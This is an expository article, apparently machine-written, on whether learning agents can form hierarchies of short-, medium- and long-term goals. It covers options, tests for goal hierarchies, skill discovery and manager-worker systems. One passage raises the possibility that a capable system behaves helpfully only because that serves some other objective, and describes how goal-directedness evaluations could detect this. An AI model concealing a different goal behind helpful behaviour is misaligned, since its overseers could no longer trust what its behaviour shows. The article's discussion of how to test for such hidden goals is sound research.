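# Whether learned agents can form hierarchies of short-, medium- and long-term goals

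## What would count as a hierarchy of goals

A learning agent is a robot or program that acts, observes the results and adjusts its later actions. The question is whether such an agent can form goals on several timescales, with the short ones serving the longer ones, without being told what the short ones should be. People do this constantly. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) describe a traveller who considers a journey to a distant city, then decides whether to fly or drive, then whether to call a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone receiver to the ear.

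A delivery robot might have the long-term goal of getting a parcel to a recipient in an office on the far side of a building by evening, which may take hours. To do that, it has to cross the building, a medium-term goal that takes minutes. To cross the building, it has to open a door, a short-term goal that takes seconds.

A goal is a condition that an agent represents internally and chooses actions to bring about. A subgoal is a goal that the agent pursues because reaching it helps to reach another goal. The top-level goal is the longest-lasting one in the hierarchy, and the others serve it. Some writers use the word "goal" more loosely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which considers human organisations as well as machines, allows goals that nobody has articulated and that observers infer from behaviour. The stricter sense is the useful one here because it excludes things that reach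 the same end state every time without representing it, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

### The vocabulary of learning agents

Most of the relevant research comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. At each time step the agent finds itself in a state (where the robot stands, whether the door is open) and takes an action, such as one small movement of a joint. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and arrives in a new state. An episode is one run from start to reset, here one delivery. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected value of

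r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the next one counts for about 37 per cent as much.

A distant outcome can shape behaviour without any intermediate goal. A flat agent, which chooses only single-step actions and has no separate level for longer decisions, can in principle follow the best possible policy, though a hierarchy might make learning easier or harder. A reward is also different from a goal. It is a training signal, and an agent can learn from it without representing the condition that its designers meant to reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent that does have an internal goal, chooses actions based on it, and computes its own reward by comparing its state with the goal.

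Sutton and colleagues introduced the option, a course of action that can last several steps, to add longer decisions. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example, "open-the-door", may start wherever there is a door, reaches for the knob and turns it, and ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. Options can also select other options, so a hierarchy can have any number of levels.

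This definition doesn't require an option to have a goal, so "keep left for ten steps" qualifies. A skill, which is a reusable behaviour selected by a code given to the policy, doesn't need a goal either. Code 7 might just make the robot follow the left-hand wall. A goal-conditioned policy comes closer to having a goal because it takes one as an extra input and acts to reach it, so the same network can open different doors depending on the input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) splits such a goal into a compact description of the condition and a function that measures progress toward it. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. It can predict that turning the knob will open the door, but it doesn't supply the goal of opening it.

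### Three meanings of unsupervised experience

Unsupervised experience is experience without rewards, task labels or subgoal labels. The phrase covers three rather different things.

The robot might learn from its own reward-free interaction, wandering about the building and pushing at doors while nobody scores what it does. It might instead watch hours of unlabelled footage of couriers at work, or contain a language model trained on a great deal of text, including instructions for delivering parcels. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, similarly divides methods that discover options into those that learn from online experience, from stored datasets, and from foundation models such as language models. However, its division concerns where the data come from, and online experience in its sense may well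 include reward.

The difference matters because recordings and text already contain other agents' goals. The couriers in the footage crossed the lobby because someone on the far side was waiting for a parcel. They slowed down at doors because they meant to go through them. A network that learns to predict the next frame will do better if it picks up these regularities, and if it later divides its own deliveries at the doors, it may have taken the division from the couriers. That would still be an achievement, since nobody labelled the doors as subgoals. But it would show that a system can recover a hierarchy from agents that have one, which is a weaker result than forming a hierarchy where there was none. (How much weaker depends on the recording. Footage of falling leaves contains nobody's goals.)

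Text reveals more about people's goals than footage does, because people write their goals down and often spell out the steps. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), though, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards, by training it to follow instructions and by reinforcement learning from people's judgements of its answers. If that is right, a model's goals can come from both the text and the later training, which is not unsupervised.

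Reward-free interaction is the cleanest of the three cases, but people still write the learning rule and build the environment, even when agents set their own goals.

### Four tests

There is no agreed definition of a hierarchy of goals. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) finds no widely accepted definition even of "AI agent", and uses a loose combination of properties instead, such as affecting the world with little human mediation and acting as if pursuing an objective. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives a six-step scale of goal complexity, from no goal to unbounded complexity, in which breaking a goal into subgoals begins at the fourth step. The scale measures what an agent can do, but not who supplied the breakdown. Klissarov and colleagues concede that it is still unclear what makes a temporal structure good. This reference therefore uses four tests of its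 own, described below: duration, subordination, persistence and origin.

In a 2012 psychology paper, *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*, Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues pointed out that researchers mean at least two incompatible things by a hierarchy of action. In a part–whole hierarchy, getting milk consists of walking to the fridge, opening it and grasping the carton. This describes the action but doesn't explain it, because a whole cannot cause its own parts. In a causal hierarchy, the goal of getting milk causes the walking. But movements also influence goals, so causation alone does not settle which level is higher. They proposed a different hierarchy, in which whatever lasts longer and stays more stable ranks higher.

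The *duration* criterion comes from that proposal. The goals must last for clearly different lengths of time, as in the parcel case, where they last hours, minutes and seconds. This is the easiest of the four criteria to satisfy and the weakest evidence by itself, because things other than goals can also last. For example, the robot's record of which floor it is on may stay constant for an hour.

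*Subordination* requires that the agent choose a lower goal because it serves a higher one, and drop it when it stops doing so. Philosophers have long distinguished instrumental goals, which are means, from terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. A subordinate goal is one that the agent itself treats as instrumental. Suppose the recipient walks into the lobby while the robot is reaching for the door. A robot with subordinate goals stops reaching and hands over the parcel. Many hierarchical systems cannot do this, because they use what Klissarov and colleagues call call-and-return execution, in which the upper level picks an option and makes no further decision until the option ends by its own rule. Hierarchical systems don't have to be designed this way. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can interrupt its options partway through and do better than it had planned.

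The third test is *persistence*, which requires the higher goal to survive the completion, failure or interruption of the lower ones. After opening the door, the robot should carry on across the building, and it should do the same if someone stops it for ten minutes to ask for directions. The 2025 paper on superintelligent agents argues that what to value is an arbitrary choice, so an agent that pursues a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice. That state may be partly outside the robot. If a dispatcher's computer resends the delivery order every second, much of the persistence belongs to the dispatcher. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that tests for something similar by checking whether a system keeps a stable goal under ambiguity and under attempts to redirect it.

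Most of the difficulty lies in *origin*, the requirement that the subgoals, the number of levels, the timescales and the top-level goal come from learning and not from the designer. An agent may have learned one of these while its designers fixed the rest. In MAXQ, a framework that Klissarov and colleagues describe, the designer writes down the whole hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns how to carry them out. In other systems the agent learns what its options do, but each option ends after a number of steps that the designer chose, or with a fixed probability 1/H at each step, so it lasts H steps on average. In the standard problem with many goals, according to Colas and colleagues, engineers define the set of goals and the rewards for reaching them in advance.

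A robot experiment by Yamashita and Tani, which Uithol and colleagues use to support their proposal, gave a mixed result. The network had 180 units, each connected to every other. The researchers designed some units so that their activity could change quickly and others so that it changed slowly. After training, the fast units encoded reusable pieces of movement and the slow units encoded the switching between pieces. The network learned these pieces without being given explicit subgoals, but the separation into fast and slow levels was built in.

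The origin test is best limited to whether anyone specified the content of the goals, the number of levels, or how long each level should last. If it also covered the choice of how an agent learns, no artificial agent could pass, because a designer always makes at least that choice. Someone will nearly always supply a delivery robot's top-level goal, but the robot can still learn everything below it.

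The subordination test assumes that higher levels send goals down to lower ones. Uithol and colleagues doubt that human action works this way, and they note that people pursue many goals at once. A swimmer's stroke, for example, makes sense only as a compromise between speed and breathing. The tests allow a lower goal to serve more than one higher goal, so opening a door may serve both the delivery and a trip to the battery charger. But they require that something in the agent select the lower goal for the sake of the higher. A system in which slow and fast processes merely influence one another could pass the duration test but fail the subordination test.

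### The locked door

A second robot might have no goals, only a fixed list of movements: forty steps forward, turn left, grip, twist, push, sixty steps forward, let go of the parcel. On an ordinary day it moves exactly as the first robot does, so an observer could draw the same tree of goals for both. de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel (2014) make the general point in *Everyday robotic action* that being able to describe an action as hierarchical need not imply anything about how the system organises it.

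Now suppose the door is locked. The second robot grips, twists and pushes, then tries to walk sixty steps through the closed door. The first robot still has to cross the building, so it gives up on this door and looks for another way round. Uithol and colleagues recount experiments in which monkeys behaved somewhat like the second robot. Graziano and Aflalo stimulated the premotor cortex of macaques for half a second to a second. The monkey's hand would close and travel to its mouth, and the mouth would open. When an object blocked the path, the arm got stuck.

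A fixed routine can still be part of a hierarchy. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested the idea that a goal-directed process chooses among whole habitual sequences as well as single actions. A robot might open doors with a habitual grip-twist-push sequence and still pass all four tests, as long as it selects the habit for a purpose and abandons it when the door doesn't move.

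One locked door does not settle the matter either, because the list could contain the branch "if the door does not open, use the side entrance". Such a branch can always be added because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, any policy for choosing options determines a flat policy over single-step actions. The flat policy's action at a given moment depends on the option being followed, which depends, partly by chance, on the whole history since the policy started. Every hierarchical agent therefore has a flat description that yields identical behaviour. A disruption is evidence of a hierarchy only if nobody prepared the agent for it.

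Psychologists disagree about whether routine action requires separate representations of goals. Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a network with no built-in levels to make coffee. It learned to handle the order of the steps flexibly and kept track of context on several timescales within a single internal representation. When they degraded that representation slightly, the network made slips like those of distracted people. They argue that routine action needs no separate elements that stand for the larger tasks. In reply, Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defended the traditional account, in which goals play a causal role. Part of their case, as de Kleijn and colleagues report it, is that people can substitute one action for another that serves the same goal. A cook who wants to turn a pancake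 can toss it or use a spatula, whereas a model without goals will treat the two as interchangeable only if its training covered both. A person buttering two slices of toast also skips the useless step of putting down the knife in between.

If some goals are subordinate to others, we would expect substitutions and omissions of this kind, so Cooper and Shallice seem to have identified the right sort of evidence. Botvinick and Plaut's network is a reason not to look for the hierarchy in a network's architecture. Klissarov and colleagues agree on this point, since they think a single undivided network may encode options or goals implicitly in its parameters.

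An agent can also behave well while pursuing the wrong goal. The robot may cross the building every day because its charger is beside the recipient's office. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this as a safety problem, since a capable system with some other objective may behave helpfully because doing so serves that objective. An experimenter could move the charger and see whether the robot still goes to the office. It would also help to find a representation of the office inside the network and test whether altering it changes the robot's route.

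*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither watching behaviour nor searching internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. The worry is fair, because an investigator who names the goal after seeing the behaviour can fit some goal to almost anything, including the robot walking into the door. Investigators can avoid this by naming the goals first, then predicting what a robot with those goals would do if the door were locked or the charger moved, and what a fixed routine would do in the same situation. The prediction can then fail, though its success would not prove that the robot has the goals in any deeper sense.

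## Theory of when subgoals help and what reward-free learning can supply

A flat agent can copy the behaviour of any hierarchical one, so theorists have looked for the benefits of a hierarchy mainly in faster learning and planning. They have also studied how much of a hierarchy an agent could learn before anyone gives it a goal.

### Why a flat policy is always enough

Reinforcement-learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full current state and that state contains everything relevant to what happens next. When the delivery robot is at a junction, how it got there doesn't affect what can happen next. Each move therefore has a best achievable value from that point on, and the robot can do no better than to take the move with the highest value. A list of one such move for every state is an optimal policy, and it contains no subgoals,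 options or random choices.

An agent therefore never needs a hierarchy to express the best behaviour, and a hierarchy can even rule that behaviour out. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and opens only with an unusual push and jiggle. A robot that must rely on a ready-made door-opening skill may never get through, even if it could by controlling its joints directly.

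The argument assumes full observation. If the robot reads the recipient's name at the dispatch desk and cannot see it afterwards, two corridors that look the same may require different moves, so the robot needs a memory. That memory could be a stored goal, but a plain record of the name would work just as well.

### What subgoals can save

Suppose the recipient is 60 steps away and the robot has four possible moves at each step. There are 4⁶⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, sequences of 60 moves, far too many to try. If the robot instead chooses among five options that last ten steps each, six choices cover the same 60 steps, and there are only 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences.

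This comparison assumes that the robot already has the right options, so that some sequence of the five options reaches the recipient. It also exaggerates the benefit, because few flat agents search through whole sequences. Many instead learn a value for each move in each state. A grid world with 104 states and four moves has only 416 such values, however long the route.

*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) proposes a measure that suits such learners better. For tasks without chance events in which only reaching the goal counts, the difficulty of learning from experience is the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. For the flat robot this is 4 × 60 = 240. A robot that keeps its four moves and adds the five options has nine actions and needs six choices, which gives 9 × 6 = 54. This saving is much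 smaller than the one in the previous calculation. If the five options are useless, the solution still takes 60 steps and the difficulty rises to 9 × 60 = 540.

Exploration is a separate problem, because an agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn from having reached it. The number of sequences matters more for exploration. Li and colleagues conclude that skills help exploration more than they help learning from experience, and they prove that in some environments a set of skills can make exploration easier but learning from experience harder.

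Options can also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions led to a result. Write q(s, o) for the value of following option o from state s. Then

q(s, o) = Σₐ π(a | s, o) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) u(o, s′) ]

u(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′, o)) q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) v(s′)

Here π(a | s, o) is the probability that the option takes action a, r(s, a) is the expected reward for that action, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The option stops in s′ with probability β(s′, o). The second line gives the value of arriving in s′ while following the option. The agent gets the option's own value in s′ if the option continues, or v(s′), the value of choosing again, if it stops.

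For an option that runs to its end after k steps, the two lines reduce to the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ v(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state in which the option ends. The value of that state reaches the state where the option began in a single update. Take a door-opening option that lasts ten steps, earns nothing on the way and ends in a state worth 1. With γ at 0.99 it is worth about 0.90 at the start. A flat agent that updates one step at a time may need ten passes over the same experience to learn this. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that hierarchical agents outperformed flat ones through this effect alone, with any help from exploration, generalisation or transfer removed.

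Planning also benefits, for a similar reason. An agent that can predict where an option will end can plan a long sequence of actions with a few predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

The gains are largest when the agent can reuse the same solution many times. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* using decision problems whose parts repeat, such as an office building with ten identical floors. They prove a limit on how much reward a learning algorithm that exploits the repetition loses compared with the best policy. They also give conditions under which planning with options that match the repeated parts takes little computation and produces a nearly optimal policy. A robot that doesn't already know the floors are alike needs additional experience to find this out.

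### What subgoals can cost

Options can slow an agent's learning even when they are correct. Jong, Hester and Stone's *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008) showed this in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agents started in the upper left room and earned a reward of 1 only at a goal near the lower right corner, so until an agent first reached the goal it could only wander at random.

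The researchers supplied four options, each of which walked to one of the doorways. An agent that had perfect versions of these options from the start learned more slowly than an agent with no options. Whenever it picked an option at random, it ended up at a doorway at least five steps from the goal, which undid any progress it had made. Options did help if the agent received them only after 20 episodes, or if it could not use them in the room with the goal. But the researchers could impose the second restriction only because they knew where the goal was.

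Jong and colleagues also questioned the earlier evidence for methods that discover options. Agents in that research often learned their options through experience replay, which updates values again from stored experience. Jong and colleagues had one agent learn doorway options through replay after episode 20 and another replay its experience without learning any options, and both improved by the same amount.

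In a further test, agents treated everything they had not yet tried as valuable, a common way to make exploration thorough. Options then made no difference. Even an option that led straight to the goal didn't help, because the agent still had to try the alternatives before it could tell that this option was best.

The agent did well in one arrangement, where the researchers removed the single-step moves outside the goal's room and left only the options, so it never had to explore the other three rooms step by step. However, an agent could hardly discover that it can skip exploring those rooms without exploring them first, which would cancel the benefit. Jong and colleagues suggest that discovery might be worthwhile if the agent can generalise, for example by learning from several empty rooms to walk straight through the next one.

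These experiments used one small grid and agents that stored a separate value for every state, so the size of the effects may not carry over to large neural networks. Options that lead away from an unknown goal are a more general problem. Klissarov and colleagues, writing much later, warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. A robot can make up for this extra learning by reusing the hierarchy over thousands of parcel deliveries, but not if it has only one parcel to deliver.

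The potential for reuse also depends on the tasks. Li and colleagues measure it by how far the solutions can be compressed. A few skills can shorten many routes if the routes share long stretches, much as a file with repeated passages compresses well, but not if the routes have little in common. They prove that in some environments, adding any skill that is a fixed sequence of moves makes learning harder. With four available moves and no two states that share a solution, this happens once incompressibility exceeds about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

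Li and colleagues tested the idea on two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube, using 31 sets of fixed sequences in each. The best improvement was smaller in environments whose solutions were less compressible. Four environments are too few to give strong evidence of a correlation, but the proofs don't depend on them. Li and colleagues also observe that most of the major successes of reinforcement learning up to 2024 did not use skills.

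### Discounting and distant goals

Discounting limits how far ahead a reward can influence a decision. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its value with a discount factor γ of 0.99, and about 0.37 with a γ of 0.999. A robot that chooses a movement ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. With a γ of 0.99, it would therefore prefer an immediate reward of 0.0001 to a reward of 1 for a delivery completed 100 seconds later.

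In the equations above, options don't reduce how much a distant reward is discounted. A journey of 1,000 steps may involve only 100 choices, but every step within an option still multiplies the value of what follows by γ. A designer could discount once per choice instead, and with γ at 0.99 the reward would then keep 0.37 of its value after 100 choices. This changes the problem, however, because a slow option is no longer discounted more than a fast one.

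Separate goals can also have separate discounts. In Klissarov and colleagues' formal definition, each goal has its own reward and its own continuation function, which sets the timescale for reaching it. The robot could discount steeply while it reaches for a handle and hardly at all while it crosses the building. If designers choose these discounts, though, they have supplied the timescales and the origin test is not met.

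### Finding subgoals from structure alone

For these reasons, it would help if an agent could find good subgoals before any particular task arrives. One approach looks for bottlenecks, small groups of states that an agent must pass through to get from one region to another. The agent builds a graph of its environment, with a point for each state and a line between states that are one step apart. A bottleneck such as a doorway then appears as a point where many routes meet.

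Betweenness is one way to measure this. For each pair of states s and t, let σ(s, t) be the number of shortest routes between them and σ(s, t | v) the number of those that pass through state v. The score of v is the sum over all pairs:

b(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

If two rooms of ten states each are joined by a single doorway state, there are 100 pairs with one state in each room. Every route between the two states in a pair goes through the doorway, so the doorway scores 100, while a corner of a room scores almost nothing.

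Other methods split the graph in two where its connections are weakest, or group the states into clusters. Klissarov and colleagues describe a clustering method by Evans and Şimşek (2023) that learns hierarchies with several levels, each on a different timescale. This is directly relevant to the duration test because the levels come from the structure of the graph. But some bottleneck methods use rewards or tasks. An early one, by McGovern and Barto, looked for states that were common on successful runs and rare on unsuccessful ones, which required a definition of success.

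Spectral methods obtain similar information from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which states are neighbours. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state. For three rooms in a row, A, B and C, the first informative eigenvector is (1, 0, −1), whose values fall steadily from A to C. The next has the signs (+, −, +) and separates the middle room from the two ends.

An eigenoption is an option rewarded for increasing one of these numbers. Under (1, 0, −1), the robot earns 1 for going from C to B and another 1 for going from B to A. It then stops, because no further move would earn a reward. The other eigenvector produces a shorter trip, from the middle room to either end. In a larger building, the eigenvectors produce trips ranging from long ones across the whole building to short local ones, so the several timescales come from the environment itself. People may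 still set how long the options last by choosing a fixed chance of ending at each step.

Bottleneck and spectral methods find places and journeys that could serve many purposes. A doorway they find is only a candidate subgoal, because nothing yet makes the robot go there to serve a higher goal. The robot must also have seen much of the building before its graph is useful.

It is less clear that bottlenecks are the right subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues say that researchers generally don't understand how aiming for bottlenecks contributes to larger objectives such as faster planning. They mention an exception, *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014), which connects hierarchies that divide at bottlenecks with efficient learning across many tasks. In that account, the best hierarchy is the one that helps most with a given set of tasks. The paper's four behavioural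 experiments suggested that people discover such hierarchies spontaneously.

The definition depends on a set of tasks, so structure alone doesn't determine which subgoals are useful. If every parcel goes to the same floor, the stairwell is a poor subgoal however central it is. The people in the experiments had also spent their lives pursuing goals, so the results are weak evidence of whether a learner without goals would divide tasks the same way.

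### What skills learned without reward guarantee

Another approach is for the robot to learn a varied set of skills before it is given a task. Many algorithms do this by maximising the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how well an observer could guess the skill from a state the robot visits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this objective produces.

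Let p(z) be the probability of choosing skill z, and let ρ(s | z) be the share of its time that the skill spends in state s, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Let ρ(s) be the average of these shares over all the skills. The mutual information is

I(s; z) = Σ p(z) ρ(s | z) [ log ρ(s | z) − log ρ(s) ]

where the sum runs over all skills and states. Grouping the terms by skill gives

I(s; z) = Σ p(z) D( ρ(· | z) ‖ ρ )

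where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The objective is therefore the average divergence of the skills from their own average, and maximising it spreads the skills out.

The environment limits how far the skills can spread. If the robot can achieve two distributions over states, it can achieve any mixture of them, so the achievable distributions form a solid shape with flat sides. A skill anywhere other than a corner is a mixture of policies at the corners. Replacing it with those policies, in the same proportions, keeps the average the same and increases the average divergence from it, so the learned skills must lie at corners. Each learned skill is therefore optimal for some reward, because expected reward is a weighted sum of the time spent in each state, and every corner maximizes some such sum.

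Not every corner gets a skill, because all the skills in use must be equally far from the average, and a corner that is closer gets probability zero. Eysenbach and colleagues show an environment with three states in which only two skills are used. An example with invented numbers gives the same result. Suppose the robot has a west room, an east room and a lobby, and three commands. Each command sends it to one of the three places with fixed probabilities, wherever it starts. The lobby is crowded, so the "lobby" command often fails. The table shows the share of time the robot spends in each place if it repeats one command, ignoring its starting position.

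| Repeated command | West room | East room | Lobby | Divergence from the average (bits) | Probability as a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | ½ |
| East | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | ½ |
| Lobby | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average of the skills | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | | |

The achievable shape here is a triangle with the three commands as its corners. The mutual information is 0.45 bits when the robot uses only "west" and "east", and would fall to 0.42 bits if "lobby" had a probability of one tenth. If someone later rewards the robot for being in the lobby, its best learned skill earns 0.10 per step, although 0.30 is possible. Switching between the two skills does not help, because the robot is in the lobby a tenth of the time with either one.

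The gap can be much wider in larger problems. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how the corners are arranged, the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten distinct skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Giving the agent more skill codes only produces duplicates. Including actions as well as states in the objective does not always help. In one example, the skills covered three of six corners whether or not the objective included actions.

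The positive result concerns the average of the skills. Suppose someone chooses a reward, and the robot has to change its starting distribution ρ into a new one, ρ\*. Eysenbach and colleagues define the difficulty of adapting as the reward the robot still misses compared with the best policy, plus D(ρ\* ‖ ρ), a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution.

The robot can always copy the best policy, ρ⁺. It then misses no reward, so its total loss (missed reward plus divergence from the start) is D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The loss therefore never exceeds the divergence between the start and the furthest achievable distribution. An adversary can force this maximum loss by setting the reward in each state s to log(ρ⁺(s) / ρ(s)), with ρ⁺ as the furthest distribution. The safest start is therefore the one whose furthest achievable distribution is as close as possible. By a theorem of information theory,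 this is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. In the example, the worst possible loss is 0.45 bits from this average, compared with 0.61 bits from the "lobby" policy.

This gives reward-free skill learning a precise justification, but only for an idealised kind of adaptation in which the robot can directly change how much time it spends in each state, without having to learn which movements produce that change. Eysenbach and colleagues call this somewhat unrealistic. The theorem also does not cover hierarchy. Each skill in the analysis runs for the whole episode, all the skills are on one level, and none serves another.

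### Whether reward-free learning can choose ends

There is a simple argument that reward-free interaction can supply an agent with means but cannot rank its final ends. The robot's record of such experience consists of states, actions and the states that followed, and it would be the same whether people wanted the parcels delivered or hidden. Any rule that chose a final end from the record alone would therefore choose the same one in both cases.

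The record does contain information about means. A route through the lobby helps with delivering parcels, hiding them or reaching the charger, and the robot can learn this without preferring any of the three. But to judge which of two routes is more useful overall, the robot needs some weighting of the ends they might serve.

One reply is that curiosity or empowerment could be the top-level goal. A curious agent seeks out things it cannot yet predict. An agent that seeks empowerment tries to keep as much influence as possible over the states it can reach later. A curious robot might open a door to explore the room behind it, and look for another way in if the door was locked. It could pass the subordination and persistence tests, provided curiosity is one of its goals and not just a reward used to train its policy.

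A critic could reply that designers chose curiosity too. A formula for curiosity does not specify any door or room, so the robot's particular aims can still come from learning. But the formula determines how those aims rank, and one that favoured familiar places would reverse the ranking given the same record. A robot that seeks whatever it cannot predict might spend the day in front of a screen of random static, and nothing in its experience would give it a reason to stop.

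People are arguably in the same position, because evolution gave them hunger and curiosity, yet nobody concludes that their goals are not their own. That may be a good reason not to require that an agent invent its final ends. But it does not show that those ends come from experience, since evolution supplied people's before they had learned anything.

A defender could also reasonably say that curiosity is part of how an agent learns, which the origin test exempts, as long as curiosity only guides exploration. If it still determines what the agent does with its knowledge afterwards, it is a final end that the designer supplied.

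## Experiments in which one network sets goals for another

Bottleneck methods find candidate subgoals but give a robot no incentive to pursue them. In manager-and-worker systems, one network, the manager, periodically sets a subgoal, and another, the worker, chooses the single-step actions that should reach it. The manager learns from the task's reward which subgoals are worth setting, so its subgoals should serve the task.

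### Managers and workers

In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, in which each level sets goals for the level below but doesn't specify how to reach them. A feudal system could have many levels. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the higher ones as working with more abstract states, so that learning happens at several resolutions of space and time. Dayan and Hinton also wanted to hide the task's reward from the lower levels and reward them only for reaching the goals they were given. If a delivery robot's higher level set the lobby as a goal, the lower level would be rewarded for getting there whether or not the lobby was on the way to the recipient.

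In 2016, Kulkarni and colleagues combined two levels with deep neural networks in a system called h-DQN, but they specified the subgoals in advance. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had the manager learn them. Their manager computes a latent state s from what the agent sees and outputs a direction g in the space of such states. The worker's extra reward at time t is

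(1/c) Σᵢ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

where i runs from 1 to c. The cosine is 1 if the latent state has moved exactly in the requested direction, 0 if it has moved at right angles to it, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. The designers set c to 10 steps. The manager learns to request directions that were followed by more reward than it expected.

Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained both networks as one by passing the worker's training signal back to the manager. They chose not to because the goals would then have been internal signals with no meaning as places to go. In the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the manager's goals clustered around recognisable waypoints. But the worker also received the game's own reward, so its training encouraged good play even if the goals were useless.

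### The moving target

When both levels learn at once, the manager's past experience goes out of date as the worker improves. Suppose that early in training the manager sets a goal five metres east, but the worker can hardly walk and moves the robot one metre north. The manager records that this goal produced that movement and earned no reward. Once the worker has learned to walk, the same goal would take the robot five metres east. The manager could discard its old experience, but it would then need far more new experience.

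Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, answered this by rewriting the old orders. In their system, HIRO, a goal is a desired change in the agent's observed state. The worker's reward is the negative of the distance between the state it reaches and the state the manager asked for. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO looks for the goal that would make the *current* worker most likely to take the recorded actions. It does so by minimising

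Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is a recorded action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action that the current worker would choose in the same state under the substitute goal. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change. In the example it might replace "five metres east" with "one metre north", which makes the record true again.

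Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which Levy and colleagues developed at about the same time, relabels goals in hindsight, treating the state the agent reached as though it had been the goal. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two kinds of relabelling in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged "ant". Both sped up learning compared with no relabelling, and HIRO's version did better.

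HIRO's results on such tasks were strong for the time. After up to ten million training steps, its best policies reached the end of a maze in 99 per cent of attempts. They succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts when the ant had to walk round a block and push it aside, and in 66 per cent when it had to push a block into a chasm and cross on top. A version without a hierarchy made almost no progress. Without the relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but did worse on the two with blocks.

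HIRO's designers chose to express its goals as positions of the ant's body and joints. When Nachum and colleagues had the manager express goals in a learned space instead, as in FeUdal Networks, success on all three tasks fell to zero. They had reimplemented that feature themselves, so the result does not directly test the original FeUdal Networks. They attribute the difference to timing, because position goals give the worker a useful reward from the first step, while learned goals do so only once they have become meaningful.

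### Options learned from reward alone

The systems above reward the worker for reaching goals. Bacon, Harb and Precup tried to do without such rewards in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), where the agent learns both the options' policies and their stopping rules from the task reward. The researchers specify no subgoals or durations, so their method is a more direct attempt to meet the origin test.

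The learning rule for stopping depends on q(s, o) − v(s), the value of keeping the current option minus the value of choosing again. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, the rule lowers the probability of stopping when this difference is positive, which makes the option last longer, and raises it when the difference is negative.

Options trained this way tend to degenerate. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe agents that either change options at every step or use one option for the whole task. The rule can cause the constant switching. If the upper level always picks the option with the highest value, then v(s) is the largest of the q(s, o), and the difference q(s, o) − v(s) can never be positive. Learning can then make options stop sooner but never make them last longer, and a small error in the estimates is enough to make another option briefly look better.

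In the second outcome, one option starts to perform better than the others, so the agent picks it more often and it improves further with practice. The reward doesn't prevent this, since a single flat policy can already be optimal. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives this as the reason options trained to maximise reward tend to disappear eventually.

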